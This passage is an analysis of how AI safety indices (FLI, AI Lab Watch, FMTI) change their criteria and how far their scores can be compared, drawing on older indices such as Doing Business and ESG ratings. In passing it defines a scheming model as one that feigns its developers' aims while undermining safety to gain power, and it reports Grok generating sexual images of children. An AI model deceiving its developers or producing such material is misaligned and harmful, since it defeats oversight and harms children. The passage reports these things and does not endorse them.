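| Alibaba Cloud | D → F | D+ → C- | F → D- | F → F | D+ → D- | D+ → D |
| xAI | D → D- | F → F | D+ → D | F → F | D → F | C → D |
| DeepSeek | D → F | D+ → D- | F → F | F → F | D → F | C- → D- |

Current Harms grades rose for four of the eight companies and fell for two, Meta and DeepSeek. Of the 21 letter grades in the table that fell, 17 are in Risk Assessment, Governance & Accountability, and Information Sharing, three domains that kept the same indicators.

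Another check is to leave out Current Harms and average the other five domains. For these two editions, FLI gives domain letters but not domain scores, so the result is a range. An F, for example, covers every score from 0 up to 0.7. xAI's overall score of 1.17 in Winter 2025 means its six domain scores added up to about 7.02. Its Current Harms grade was an F, so the other five scores averaged between 1.26 and 1.40. The same calculation for Summer 2026 gives 0.64 to 0.78.

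| Developer | Change in overall score | Change without Current Harms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | −0.01 | −0.16 to 0.00 |
| OpenAI | −0.03 | −0.17 to −0.02 |
| Google DeepMind | −0.07 | −0.16 to −0.01 |
| Meta | +0.22 | +0.31 to +0.48 |
| Z.ai | −0.24 | −0.50 to −0.36 |
| Alibaba Cloud | −0.11 | −0.28 to −0.12 |
| xAI | −0.52 | −0.78 to −0.47 |
| DeepSeek | −0.55 | −0.61 to −0.45 |
| Mean | −0.16 | −0.29 to −0.12 |

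With Current Harms excluded, Meta's score still rises, Anthropic's falls or stays level, and the other companies' scores still fall. The average probably falls slightly more than in the full index. Meta is the only company whose result the new indicators may have noticeably worsened, since the reviewers cited a $375 million jury finding against it over children's safety.

The new indicators may still have had an effect that these figures can't show. OpenAI's Current Harms grade rose from a C- to a C, but it might have risen further if reviewers hadn't seen a list of lawsuits over suicides. However, reviewers had already taken such cases into account before there was an indicator for them. FLI's press release for the previous edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), attributed that winter's low Current Harms scores partly to incidents involving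 ChatGPT.

Grades in the other domains could have fallen for several reasons. OpenAI's Risk Assessment grade may have been lower because of what the company disclosed. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to internal use of the model, and reviewers criticized the company because the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. The 2026 survey also included questions about companies' ties to their outside testers, and the panel had changed slightly.

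Reviewers may also expect more as models become more powerful. FLI told its first panel to hold industry leaders to a higher standard because stronger capabilities probably pose more risk. Its 2026 report opens with Anthropic's Mythos, which found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities without human guidance. A reviewer could reasonably give the same precautions a lower grade in 2026 than in 2025 because they now have to contain a more dangerous system. The lower grade would then mean that the company's safety work had fallen behind its models, even if the company had not cut back on it.

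### "Meta improves and xAI deteriorates"

FLI lists this as one of its key findings for 2026, citing Meta's rise from sixth to fourth place and xAI's fall from fourth to seventh. These rank changes are weak evidence because only 0.07 points separated fourth place from sixth in Winter 2025. Meta would have come fourth in 2026 even if its score had stayed at 1.10, because the scores of the companies just above it fell.

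The scores support the finding better than the ranks do. Meta's score rose by 0.22 because its letter grades improved in four domains, and the reviewers credited the company with more testing and a more detailed safety framework. xAI's score fell by 0.52, which is too much for a letter-grade boundary or one reviewer's slightly lower grade to explain.

But Meta and xAI are the only returning companies whose response to FLI's survey changed. Meta answered in 2026 after not responding to either survey in 2025, while xAI stopped answering. Responding is an indicator in Information Sharing, and the answers, such as details of whistleblowing policies, provide evidence for other domains. Information Sharing and Governance & Accountability together account for 0.17 to 0.43 of the 0.52 points that xAI lost. Some of that loss may reflect missing answers rather than worse practices, although not answering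 does make a company less open.

The survey can't explain every drop, since DeepSeek didn't answer it either time and fell even further than xAI. There was also serious new evidence against xAI, including reports that its Grok model had mass-generated sexual images of children. That evidence could hardly affect xAI's overall score, because the company already had an F in Current Harms, and even a fall from the top of the F range to zero would have lowered the overall score by less than 0.12 points.

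### The retreat from safety pledges

Much of the press coverage in July 2026 was about broken promises rather than grades. Axios led with the finding that the largest companies had weakened key commitments, and several other headlines listed on the Future of Life Institute's website were similar. The finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous.

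This claim doesn't depend on the grades, which would be poor evidence for it. The pledges belong to the Safety Frameworks domain, where Anthropic rose from a C+ to a B- and Meta from a D+ to a C-. OpenAI's grade stayed the same, and only Google DeepMind's fell. Someone who saw only the scorecard would conclude that two of the four companies had improved their safety frameworks.

Both can be true, because one letter grade covers the whole domain. The reviewers criticized Anthropic for replacing a commitment to pause unilaterally with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. But they judged its framework the most detailed, with defined thresholds, an official responsible for the policy and outside reviews of its risk reports. These strengths apparently outweighed the weaker pledge. Someone who thinks the pause commitment was the most important part of the framework could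 reasonably disagree with the B-.

The evidence for the retreat is the companies' own documents, which anyone can compare with earlier versions. It is therefore less vulnerable than the grades to Axios's objection that FLI has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that its panel includes prominent researchers who share its concerns. However, FLI's summary doesn't date the changes, so it doesn't show that all four companies weakened their pledges after the previous edition. It also doesn't show that the companies reversed their position on military work after that edition, because FLI dates the reversal only to between 2024 and 2026.

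### Claims about the 2025 grades

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025), a two-page summary of the Summer 2025 edition, reported "modest progress by some companies". The average score of the six companies from the first edition rose from 1.25 to 1.57, but FLI had replaced most of its indicators between the two editions. The clearest progress was in Safety Frameworks, where Meta and xAI each rose from 0.35 to 1.5. Neither had published a framework in time for the first edition, but both had by the second, though xAI's was a draft.

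The summary also said that companies had abandoned voluntary commitments, and the full report gives examples that don't depend on grades. Zhipu AI hadn't published the safety framework it had promised in Seoul, and OpenAI had failed to meet its commitments to Superalignment, its project on controlling superhuman AI. OpenAI's grade for Existential Safety also fell from a D- to an F, but its score fell only from 0.93 to 0.67. The reviewers' observation that the company had lost most of its researchers in this area is more informative than the lower grade.

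FLI's press release for that edition, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025), announced a change in ranking. Google DeepMind fell behind even though its score rose from 1.55 to 1.76, because OpenAI's rose much more, from 1.32 to 2.10. Hardin partly attributes OpenAI's increase to greater transparency, including a published whistleblower policy and the company's answers to the survey.

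FLI published domain scores for both editions, so this explanation can be checked. OpenAI went from 0.23 points behind Google DeepMind to 0.34 ahead, a swing of 0.57. Information Sharing contributed only 0.04 of that, because both companies rose to 3.0 in the domain. They probably rose so far partly because FLI had moved lobbying, for which reviewers had criticized both companies, to another domain. Governance contributed 0.16, mostly because Google DeepMind's score fell.

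The largest part of the swing, 0.22 points, came from Current Harms, where OpenAI rose from 1.68 to 3.0 and Google DeepMind stayed at 2.5. In the first edition's jailbreaking tests, OpenAI's models had been especially vulnerable and Google DeepMind's had been the most robust. FLI then replaced those tests, which could well have helped OpenAI overtake Google DeepMind. But the change may explain only part of OpenAI's gain, because OpenAI also had a newer model and reviewers noted some improvement in its robustness.

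FLI said in both 2025 editions that the gap between the leading companies and the rest was growing. The scores in the first of these editions appeared to support this. Among the six original companies, the average lead of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind over the other three grew from 0.83 to 1.20 points, but the two figures were based on very different sets of indicators.

The second time, in December 2025, Cumming described "a clear and growing divide", but the leaders' advantage in overall score had narrowed from 1.35 to 1.25 points among the seven companies in both 2025 editions. It had clearly narrowed in Information Sharing, one of the three domains the press release lists as showing the gulf. By Summer 2026, the gap between the same two groups had widened to 1.49 points, mainly because xAI and DeepSeek scored much lower.

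## What happened when AI Lab Watch replaced its scorecard?

AI Lab Watch replaced its entire scorecard in May 2025. The site's author, Zach Stein-Perlman, rewrote the criteria and weights, so the old and new totals measure different things. Anthropic had 48 percent on the old scorecard and 27 percent on the new one, but this drop is no evidence that the company became less careful.

### The first scorecard

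Stein-Perlman launched the site on April 30, 2024, without funding or an organization behind him. He wrote in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024) that he had originally hoped to attract public attention, but by the launch he mainly wanted feedback on whether to continue. He expected someone else to soon build a version better suited to the public, with more widely accepted criteria, a credible organization behind it and recognized experts doing the scoring. FLI's first index, published that December, fits this description well.

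The scorecard covered Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta. Its categories included deployment, risk assessment, training, scalable alignment (keeping models under control as they become more capable), security, internal governance, and alignment program (research on making models behave as intended).

Each criterion within a category had its own weight. In internal governance, whistleblower policies accounted for about 30 percent of the points, and not using non-disparagement agreements accounted for about 20 percent. In training, a company earned twice as many points for having someone work on supervising very capable models as for red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Dan H, a commenter from the Center for AI Safety, objected that the site claimed to cover extreme risks but mostly reflected one of them, the loss of human control over AI.

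Another early commenter, who had given feedback before the launch, thought the scorecard was somewhat arbitrary in requiring specific countermeasures, and feared that its approach made this unavoidable. The main example was deployment, where companies earned points for checking customers' identities and enforcing usage rules. A company can't do either consistently once anyone can download its model. But releasing a low-risk model this way may be reasonable, so a company with a sound policy on when to stop could lose points for a sensible decision.

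Stein-Perlman agreed this was a flaw. He suggested also giving the point to a company that showed it was ready to check identities and had set a level of risk at which it would start. He hadn't worked this out earlier because he didn't think it would change any company's score at the time. The commenter saw a problem with this solution too, because a company might then earn points just by saying it would act later.

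Stein-Perlman was himself wary of promises. Dan H argued that OpenAI deserved credit for committing 20 percent of its computing power to its Superalignment team, and another author could easily have agreed. Stein-Perlman replied that the pledge covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, and might amount to little by 2027.

### Three points for an email

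The scores relied mostly on public information. Stein-Perlman also sent questions to the companies, but he had received almost no answers when he published most of the questions a week later in *Questions for labs*. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic then sent him corrections, including two facts that weren't public. One was that Anthropic's commitment to test its models every three months also applied after release. A drafting error had left this out of the company's policy.

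After these corrections, Stein-Perlman raised Anthropic's score from 45 to 48, apparently the overall total, though he didn't specify. The score rose because he had learned more about Anthropic's safety practices, not because the practices had changed. No other company had sent substantive corrections by then, so the others had no similar chance to gain points.

Public information was a particularly poor guide to security. Dan H thought the security scores seemed backward, because large technology companies have far more experience protecting their systems than Anthropic or OpenAI. Stein-Perlman shared the impression that Google's security was better, but couldn't find objective criteria that would show this using public information. He put disclaimers about this in several places on the site.

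### The 2025 replacement

Stein-Perlman (2025) announced the new scorecard on May 26 in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*. He wrote that he "redid the content from scratch" and that it was now up to date and of higher quality. The table shows the scores on AI Lab Watch (2025) as of July 13, in percent.

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
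|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27 | 44 | 29 | 32 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Boosting safety research | 14 | 68 | 56 | 37 | 28 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Misuse prevention | 12 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prep for extreme security | 12 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Risk info sharing | 8 | 35 | 13 | 32 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
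| Planning | 6 | 14 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted total | 100 | 27 | 21 | 17 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

A scheming model pretends to share its developers' aims while undermining safety measures to gain power. The scheming category covers how well a company prepares to prevent this, or at least to catch such a model, especially when its own staff use the model before release. The planning category covers preparation for the possibility that dangerous capabilities appear soon and safety turns out to be difficult.

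Some of the old categories have rough counterparts in the new scorecard, judging by their names and descriptions.

| 2024 category | Closest 2025 category | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Risk assessment | same name, rewritten criteria |
| Deployment | Misuse prevention | partial: the old category also favored keeping model weights private |
| Security | Prep for extreme security | same topic; the new standard includes attacks by the most capable hacking organizations |
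| Alignment program | Boosting safety research | fairly close; the new category also rewards help for outside researchers |
| Training, scalable alignment | Scheming risk prevention | loose |
| Internal governance | none | whistleblowing no longer has a category that clearly covers it |

None of the old categories in the table corresponds closely to planning or risk info sharing. In 2024, one reader suggested adding a row on transparency, and risk info sharing partly covers that topic.

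The misuse category also seems to reflect the criticism about specific countermeasures. It grades companies on preparing to prevent catastrophic misuse once their models can enable it, which is close to the solution Stein-Perlman had suggested a year earlier. Companies still scored between 0 and 12 percent in this category.

### Weights that follow current importance

AI Lab Watch weights its criteria and categories by how important they currently are for safety and by how much signal they provide. So an important topic can get a low weight if the available criteria measure it badly, and its weight could rise if companies start publishing better evidence on it.

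Under this rule, a company's total can change just because Stein-Perlman changes his mind about the risks. If he became more worried about scheming and moved ten percentage points of weight to it from safety research, Anthropic's total would fall from 27 to 21 percent, Google DeepMind's from 21 to 16 and OpenAI's from 17 to 14. Meta would fall from 5 to 2 and drop behind xAI, which would stay at 3.

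The weights affect the order of the top three companies less than the order of the other four, whose totals are all within four points of each other. If all seven categories counted equally, Anthropic would have about 26 percent, Google DeepMind 20 and OpenAI 15, close to their published totals.

Such a rule makes sense for readers who want to know which company is best prepared today, because weights fixed in 2024 might not reflect the dangers that matter most now. But if the weights change with the author's view of the risks, readers can't compare totals over time.

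### Why the totals can't be compared

Anthropic's drop from 48 to 27 percent could come entirely from the new choice of categories. Scheming, misuse and security make up 45 percent of the 2025 weight, and no company scored more than 12 percent in any of them. Without these three, Anthropic's weighted average is about 46 percent, close to its old total. This doesn't show that its practices stayed the same, because the criteria in the other four categories were also new.

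The ranking changed too. In 2024 a reader noted that the site ranked OpenAI and Anthropic as the least bad companies, but by July 2025 Google DeepMind was ahead of OpenAI by almost four points. Its biggest leads were in safety research (2.7 points) and planning (1.6), while OpenAI did better on risk assessment and information sharing. Google DeepMind might already have been ahead in 2024 under the new criteria, but it's impossible to tell from the totals because the announcement doesn't include scores for the 2024 evidence under those criteria.

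Even an unchanged score in a category with the same name is hard to interpret. Microsoft scored 1 percent for risk assessment on the first scorecard and again in July 2025. It evidently did very little of what either set of criteria required, but it could have made progress on things neither set covered.

Two rubrics can also give very different results for the same company at about the same time. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' published safety frameworks on 65 criteria. Meta got 21 percent, compared with the total of 5 that the paper cites from AI Lab Watch, while Google DeepMind got 20 on both. The paper explains the difference by noting that other assessments also consider things like safety research and model cards. If the choice of rubric can make a 16-point difference for Meta within a year, a 21-point drop for Anthropic after AI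 Lab Watch completely rewrote its scorecard is not surprising.

The paper's figure of 20 percent for Google DeepMind is also a point lower than the July 13 figure. Stein-Perlman updated the site between editions, so anyone citing a total needs to give the date as well as the edition. Rounding can also cause a one-point difference. In 2024 some overall scores were a point higher in his spreadsheet than on the site, probably because the site rounded down.

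### What the author thought of the numbers

In the announcement, Stein-Perlman wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw the scorecard as a collection of information. AI Lab Watch also warned on its home page that the weights and the scores on particular criteria were largely judgment calls.

Hatfield-Dodds asked why the site had so many numbers if its author felt that way. Stein-Perlman replied that the numbers conveyed a lot of real information and were much better than any existing substitute. He said he didn't know how to make them less prominent without losing their value. A commenter who had helped design the site added that the numbers help readers find the interesting parts, such as categories where companies differ a lot. Roughly accurate scores are enough for this.

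Another commenter asked what a score of 100, 50 or 37 percent meant. Part of the answer is in the 2025 table. A company that matched the best score in every category would total only about 29 percent, so more than two thirds of the points were for things no company had done or shown it had done. Anthropic's 27 percent was therefore close to the best existing practice but very far from what Stein-Perlman thought companies ought to do.

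Such numbers can lose their context when others reuse them. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) averages Stein-Perlman's scores with those of SaferAI and FLI to produce an "Average Safety Score", which ranges from 17 to 51 percent for five large AI companies. The components have very different scales. For example, Anthropic's 2.64 in FLI's Summer 2025 edition is just over 60 percent of the maximum, while its score on AI Lab Watch is 27 percent. Replacing Anthropic's 2025 AI Lab Watch total with its 2024 total would raise its average by seven points.

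### What is still usable

Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025. The latest issue of its newsletter that Reletter lists is from the same month and covers companies' lobbying and policy positions.

The scores date from mid-2025 and shouldn't be used to describe the companies today. Some went out of date within weeks. For example, xAI published its risk management framework and first model card after the July 13 update, so its total of 3 percent reflects neither. The documents might not have raised it much, though, because Stein-Perlman called the framework "dreadful".

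His observations about particular practices at specific dates are more durable because they don't depend on weights. In mid-2025, he found that companies' published safety policies planned for only the third or fourth of five security levels, even for powerful AI. He also noted that companies had until recently argued that their models were safe because they lacked dangerous capabilities, but had begun to rely on safeguards instead. Readers can check both claims against the companies' documents from that time. A companion site that AI Lab Watch announced with the new scorecard analyzes companies' tests for dangerous capabilities in more detail.

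AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' commitments* describes the site's page listing company promises as separate from the scorecard, so replacing the scorecard didn't affect that page. An old list of promises can even be more useful than an old score, because later readers can compare new policies with it. The list could help to date the weakened pledges that FLI reported in July 2026.

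## How have older indices handled changed criteria?

AI Lab Watch replaced its scorecard without regrading the old evidence. Publishers of older indices on business regulation, corruption, health security and corporate sustainability have also rewritten their criteria, and most did more to connect the old scores with the new.

### Doing Business and Chile

The World Bank's Doing Business index ranked about 190 economies by how easy their regulations made tasks such as registering property and paying taxes. In January 2018 the Bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, told the Wall Street Journal that changes to the method had hurt Chile's ranking under its socialist president, Michelle Bachelet. He soon withdrew the suggestion of political bias, but not the claim that the changes had hurt Chile's ranking.

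In *Why the World Bank Should Ditch the "Doing Business" Rankings*, Sandefur and Wadhwa of the Center for Global Development, a think tank, recalculated the rankings for 2006 to 2018 using a fixed set of indicators and countries. In the official rankings, Chile fell under Bachelet, rose under her conservative successor and fell again when she returned. In a follow-up post for the center, *A Change in World Bank Methodology (Not Reform) Explains India’s Rise* (2018), they write that this pattern "disappears" under a more consistent method.

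Romer, in *Doing Business*, a post on his own website, recalculated the last of these falls using only the variables that the Bank had collected in every year from 2013 to 2017. Chile fell 5 places on those variables, compared with 21 in the published ranking.

Romer warns that his approach is only one of many ways to hold the method constant. The Bank added no new measures between 2016 and 2017, so the published ranking also used a constant method for that year. Yet Chile rose in the published ranking and fell in Romer's.

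The remaining fall doesn't show that Chile's regulations got worse, either. Mother Jones' *Lopez-Claros Replies to Charges of Gaming World Bank Rankings* (2018) excerpts a reply from Augusto Lopez-Claros, who had been in charge of the index. He conceded that some of the decline came from the new methods, but added that other countries had been doing more. Over four editions, Chile made two reforms, Colombia six and Mexico eight.

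Whenever the Bank made a major change, it rescored the previous year with the new method. Morck and Shou (2018), in *On the Integrity of the “Ease of Doing Business” Indicators*, used these pairs of scores to measure the effect of each revision. The scale runs from 0 to 100, and the differences are rounded.

| Edition with the new method | Chile, old method | Chile, new method | Chile's change | Average economy's change |
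|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 72.8 | 71.8 | −1.0 | −0.9 |
| 2016 | 71.9 | 70.9 | −1.0 | −1.1 |
| 2017 | 71.2 | 70.4 | −0.7 | −0.3 |

Over the three revisions, Chile lost only about 0.4 points more than the average economy. This could still cost it many places, because many economies have similar scores and those ranked near Chile may have lost less than the average. Morck and Shou, who audited the index from outside, found no evidence that staff had manipulated Chile's data. (The Bank discontinued the index in 2021 after finding irregularities in the data of several other countries, including China.)

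The double scores also let researchers join the old series to the new one, as Sandefur and Wadhwa did for India. In 2014 India scored 81.25 for access to credit under the old method and 65 under the new one. They multiplied its later credit scores by 81.25/65, or 1.25, so that the change of method no longer caused a drop. India officially rose 30 places in the 2018 edition, from 130th to 100th, but only 5 in the joined series. They first published a figure of 7, then corrected it after a reader who had downloaded their data and code found a mistake.

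The World Bank defended the changes as improvements. In the Center for Global Development's *Wrong Criticisms of Doing Business* (2018), Shanta Devarajan, a senior economist at the Bank, wrote that an outside review had recommended broader indicators and that the Bank discouraged comparisons across such changes. He also pointed out that the Bank could not continue some old measures because it no longer collected the data, such as the number of documents a trader needs at the border.

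But the Bank's own press release had announced that India "jumps" in the rankings. Morck and Shou expected readers to keep ignoring warnings against comparing years, because readers care about whether a country is improving. They called the double scores "helpful, but inadequate", since each one reached back only a year. They suggested a second, stable index made up of the parts that had not changed much, such as the costs and delays that businesses face. A publisher that promotes its rankings has a strong reason to do this, because readers will compare years anyway, but it has to plan the second index while it is still collecting the old data.

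### The Corruption Perceptions Index

Transparency International, an anti-corruption organization, has published its Corruption Perceptions Index since 1995. The index combines assessments by experts and business people into one score per country. Before 2012, it used only each country's rank in each assessment. Saisana and Saltelli (2012), in *Corruption Perceptions Index 2012 Statistical Assessment*, explain that using ranks discarded information about how far apart the countries were. A country's score could also change because the assessments of other countries had changed.

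Since 2012 Transparency International has converted each source to a common scale and averaged the results:

converted score = 45 + 20 × (country's score − baseline mean) ÷ baseline standard deviation

A country one standard deviation above the mean gets 65. The mean and standard deviation come from a baseline year, so a country's score no longer falls just because others improve.

Transparency International did not recalculate earlier scores when it changed the method for its Corruption Perceptions Index (CPI) in 2012. It declared a break in series, and *The ABCs of the CPI* still says that only results from 2012 onward can be compared. The scale also changed from 0–10 to 0–100, which makes it harder to compare a 2011 score with a 2012 score by accident.

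Some people compared the scores anyway. FM Magazine's *Struggling European nations seen as more corrupt, report shows* covered the 2012 results and described Greece as "now viewed as more corrupt", although it warned that scores from different years were not fully comparable. Many academic studies of corruption also ignored the problem, according to Gründler and Potrafke (2019), who restricted their own analysis of economic growth to 2012–2018.

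Older data can still be useful after a break in series. *Determining trends for perceived levels of corruption* constructs trends for 61 countries from 1995 to 2005 by using only sources that stayed in the index. These sources serve much the same purpose as common indicators, but the trends cover only about a third of the countries now in the index.

Keeping the new series comparable has taken continued work, because the organizations that supply the 13 sources also change their methods. Transparency International had to recalculate the baseline in 2016, 2017 and 2024, according to its *Corruption Perceptions Index Technical Methodology Note* (2025). The 2024 recalculation came after the World Economic Forum changed how it aggregates its survey of executives. Each time, Transparency International compared the new mean and standard deviation with those of 2012, found no statistically significant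 difference and kept 2012 as the reference year. This check is sensible, but it can miss real differences that are small.

Some kinds of drift can also go undetected. The Global Anticorruption Blog's *Post-2012 CPI Scores Can’t Be Compared Across Time, Either* (2014) argues that the Corruption Perceptions Index inherits any inconsistency in its sources. The experts behind those sources may change from year to year, or may judge a country against an unstated standard that shifts. FLI's index has the same weakness.

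Transparency International is more cautious than FLI about small changes. It reports which changes are statistically significant and notes that there are often few or no significant changes between two consecutive years. FLI gave OpenAI a downward arrow for losing 0.03 points.

Over longer periods, the series does show trends, with Transparency International (2026) counting 50 countries whose scores have declined significantly since 2012. It can make that comparison because it broke with its earlier scores once and then kept the new ones comparable from year to year. An AI index that declares a break and rewrites its criteria again a year later would lose its old trend and have too few comparable years to show a new one.

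### The Global Health Security Index

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first Global Health Security Index in October 2019. It assessed how well 195 countries could prevent, detect and respond to disease outbreaks. COVID-19 emerged a few months later, and the publishers revised the index heavily for the second edition in 2021.

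Economist Impact's *GHS Index Methodology* (2021) describes the changes. The index grew from 140 to 171 questions, with new ones on topics such as contact tracing and misinformation. Some yes-or-no questions gained a middle score for countries with a plan for only one disease. The publishers also dropped the weights experts had set in 2019 and counted all six categories equally, because the pandemic had shown that two low-weighted categories, health systems and general risk, mattered a great deal.

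According to the GHS Index website, the index's team then rescored the first edition by applying the 2021 framework to information that was public through 2019. This gave every country a new 2019 score and ranking. The team applied the equal weights to the 2019 data too.

The GHS Index's average score appeared to fall between 2019 and 2021 only because the criteria changed. The average in the original 2019 edition was 40.2 out of 100, and GHS Index's *Global preparedness* puts the 2021 average at 38.9, a fall of 1.3 points. When the 2019 scores are recalculated on the 2021 criteria, their average is 38.8, so the average rose by 0.1.

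This was possible because Economist Impact, which did the research, counted only public documents and data in 2021. Governments could comment on their provisional results, and 19 did, but their comments could change a score only if they pointed to public evidence. The researchers could therefore use older laws and plans to answer the new questions. The FMTI team would find this harder with its 2024 edition, for which companies wrote reports in answer to the old questions. If a company's report doesn't include how many people work on a model, the reason may be that the team didn't ask for it.

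Back-scoring also means judging earlier years by later ideas of what matters. The 2021 criteria partly reflect lessons from a pandemic that had not begun when countries made their 2019 plans. Most countries that got the new middle score in 2021 had plans specific to COVID-19, which they could not have had in the first edition. Those plans are a real change, but they are weaker evidence of whether a country is ready for the next disease.

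Readers who disagree with the equal weights can change them in the publishers' spreadsheet, which holds both years' data. If they accept the 2021 questions, they can then check whether a country's improvement depends on the weights.

### Corporate ESG ratings

ESG ratings score companies on environmental, social and governance matters, mainly for investors. In April 2020 the data company Refinitiv stopped giving companies half marks for yes-or-no items they had not reported on and gave them zero instead, to encourage disclosure. It also gave items different weights in different industries, and applied both changes to scores from past years.

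Suppose a company answers yes on four of ten items and says nothing about the other six. Under the old rule it would collect seven marks, four for its answers and three for its silence. Under the new rule it gets four, although it has disclosed exactly the same information. (Refinitiv then ranks companies against their peers, so the effect on a final score is less direct.)

*Do Firms Care About ESG Ratings?* (Kiesel and Schnitzler, 2024) compares scores for the same companies and years, downloaded in February and September 2020. Scores fell by an average of 7.8 points out of 100, and 86 percent of companies lost points. Because the companies and years were identical, this is close to a direct measurement of a new rubric's effect on scores. There is no equivalent figure for the FMTI's 2025 revision.

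Like the Global Health Security Index, Refinitiv applied new rules to earlier years. But its new scores replaced the old ones in its database, so researchers who had not saved a copy could no longer see the scores investors had seen at the time.

Berg, Fabisik and Sautner (2021), in *Is History Repeating Itself?*, compared scores they had downloaded in September 2018 with a download from September 2020. Both downloads had scores for the same 29,828 combinations of company and year between 2011 and 2017. The median score was 18 percent lower in the newer version. Only 70 percent of the scores in the original top tenth were still in the top tenth after the rewriting.

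They then tested whether a company's environmental and social score predicted its later stock returns, using 20,874 observations. The original scores had essentially no relationship with returns. In the rewritten data, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with returns 0.94 percentage points higher per year, a statistically significant result. Investors could not have earned this extra return, because the rewritten scores didn't exist when they would have had to buy the shares.

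Part of the explanation is that the rewriting tended to raise companies' environmental and social scores for years in which their shares had done well. Berg and colleagues suspect a commercial motive, since ratings that seem to predict returns are easier to sell to investors. Their results are consistent with this but don't prove intent.

In Wealth Professional's *Should investors watch out for ESG data revisionism?*, Refinitiv rejected the accusation of secrecy, saying it had announced the 2020 changes and discussed them with clients beforehand. Berg and colleagues had acknowledged that announcement. They say other revisions were unannounced, such as those between two downloads six weeks apart in early 2021. Between those downloads, 86 percent of the historical scores changed, mostly by small amounts, although the underlying data changed for only 6 percent of companies. Some of the score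 changes could be innocent, because Refinitiv scores companies relative to one another, so correcting one company's data can shift its peers' scores.

In January 2021 Refinitiv began selling a separate subscription to the scores as they had stood on earlier dates. An AI index could offer the equivalent at almost no cost. A publisher that regrades an earlier edition can keep the original scores online next to the new ones and label each set with its date and rubric.

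Kiesel and Schnitzler also found that, of the companies that had lost more than 10 points, only 40 percent had published a sustainability report before the change, and over 80 percent had done so two years later. They don't claim that the stricter rule caused the increase, because it had already begun before 2020. The same caution would apply if AI companies disclosed more after an index made its criteria stricter.

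### Where AI indices differ

The older indices cover far more subjects. With about 190 economies, Morck and Shou could subtract the average effect of a revision and see whether Chile was unusual. Only nine developers appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions of the FMTI, so a single company can shift the average considerably. With so few companies, readers would learn little from a statistical test like Transparency International's.

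On the other hand, regrading is much less work for the FMTI than for the Global Health Security Index. Applying the 2025 FMTI criteria to all 14 reports from 2024 would take 1,400 decisions, about as many as the team makes for a normal edition. The Global Health Security Index has more than 33,000 answers (171 questions for each of 195 countries), though some come straight from existing databases.

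AI products also change faster than countries do. Chile remained the same country through every revision of Doing Business, but the FMTI would have compared different flagship models in 2025 even with identical criteria. AI criteria also go out of date sooner. The FMTI's first rubric needed replacing after two years, while Transparency International has kept the same reference year since 2012.

The last difference is that AI companies can easily withdraw disclosure. A law normally stays in force until a government repeals it, and the repeal is usually public. But an AI company can stop disclosing a fact by leaving it out of the documents for its next model, as AI21 Labs did with its training compute. It can also edit or delete a web page, so anyone who wants to regrade old evidence needs copies saved at the time. A single edition of the index doesn't show such withdrawals, because a developer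 that stops publishing a figure gets the same zero as one that never published it.

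## Which methods would keep scores comparable?

A publisher can rewrite its criteria and still publish comparable scores, but this takes extra work, some of it before the new edition comes out. According to the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to combining many measures into one score, data are consistent over time if they rest on the same concepts, definitions and methods, or if any differences "are explained and can be allowed for".

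To allow for a difference, the publisher needs to know its size. For the hypothetical developer with ten indicators, the missing number was the score of 40 that the developer's old documents would have received under the new rubric. Some methods calculate this score, some estimate it, and some don't need it.

### Comparing only unchanged indicators

The cheapest method uses only common indicators. The publisher takes the developers scored in both editions and counts how many of the common indicators each one met in each year:

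change = 100 × (indicators met now − indicators met before) ÷ number of common indicators

A developer that met five of the FMTI's nine common indicators in 2024 and four in 2025 would fall from 56 to 44 percent. One changed answer moves its score by 11 points, compared with one point on the full index. An average over the nine returning developers is steadier. It uses 81 pairs of results, so one changed answer moves it by only 1.2 points.

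Exam boards take this further in what they call test equating. They repeat some old questions in a new exam, and the results on those questions show how much of a change in average marks comes from the candidates and how much from a harder paper. The same arithmetic works for an index, with both changes in percentage points:

effect of the new rubric = change in average total score − change in average score on common indicators

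Suppose the average score of nine developers falls from 55 to 49, and together they lose a net three of their 81 results on the common indicators. Their average on those indicators then falls 3.7 points, which leaves 2.3 points of the overall fall to attribute to the new rubric. If they had lost two more results, the fall on the common indicators would be 6.2 points, and the new rubric would seem to have had almost no effect instead of looking harder.

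The calculation also assumes that the common indicators are typical of the whole rubric, and the FMTI's common indicators probably aren't. On the four that can be partly checked, developers lost at least seven points between 2024 and 2025. If no gains offset this loss and the other five indicators showed no net change, the average score on the common indicators would have fallen by 8.6 points. The same developers' average total score fell by only 6.1 points, so the new rubric would seem to have raised scores by 2.5 points.

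The sample is more likely to be lopsided. Two of the four indicators cover the stages of training and the aim of each stage, so a developer that stops describing its training loses both points. Wan and colleagues also describe the groups of indicators for some 2025 topics, such as accountability and monitoring after release, as completely new.

Identical wording doesn't guarantee identical grading either. To keep an indicator truly common, the publisher has to save the notes for graders and a record of how they decided borderline cases.

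### Scoring one year under both rubrics

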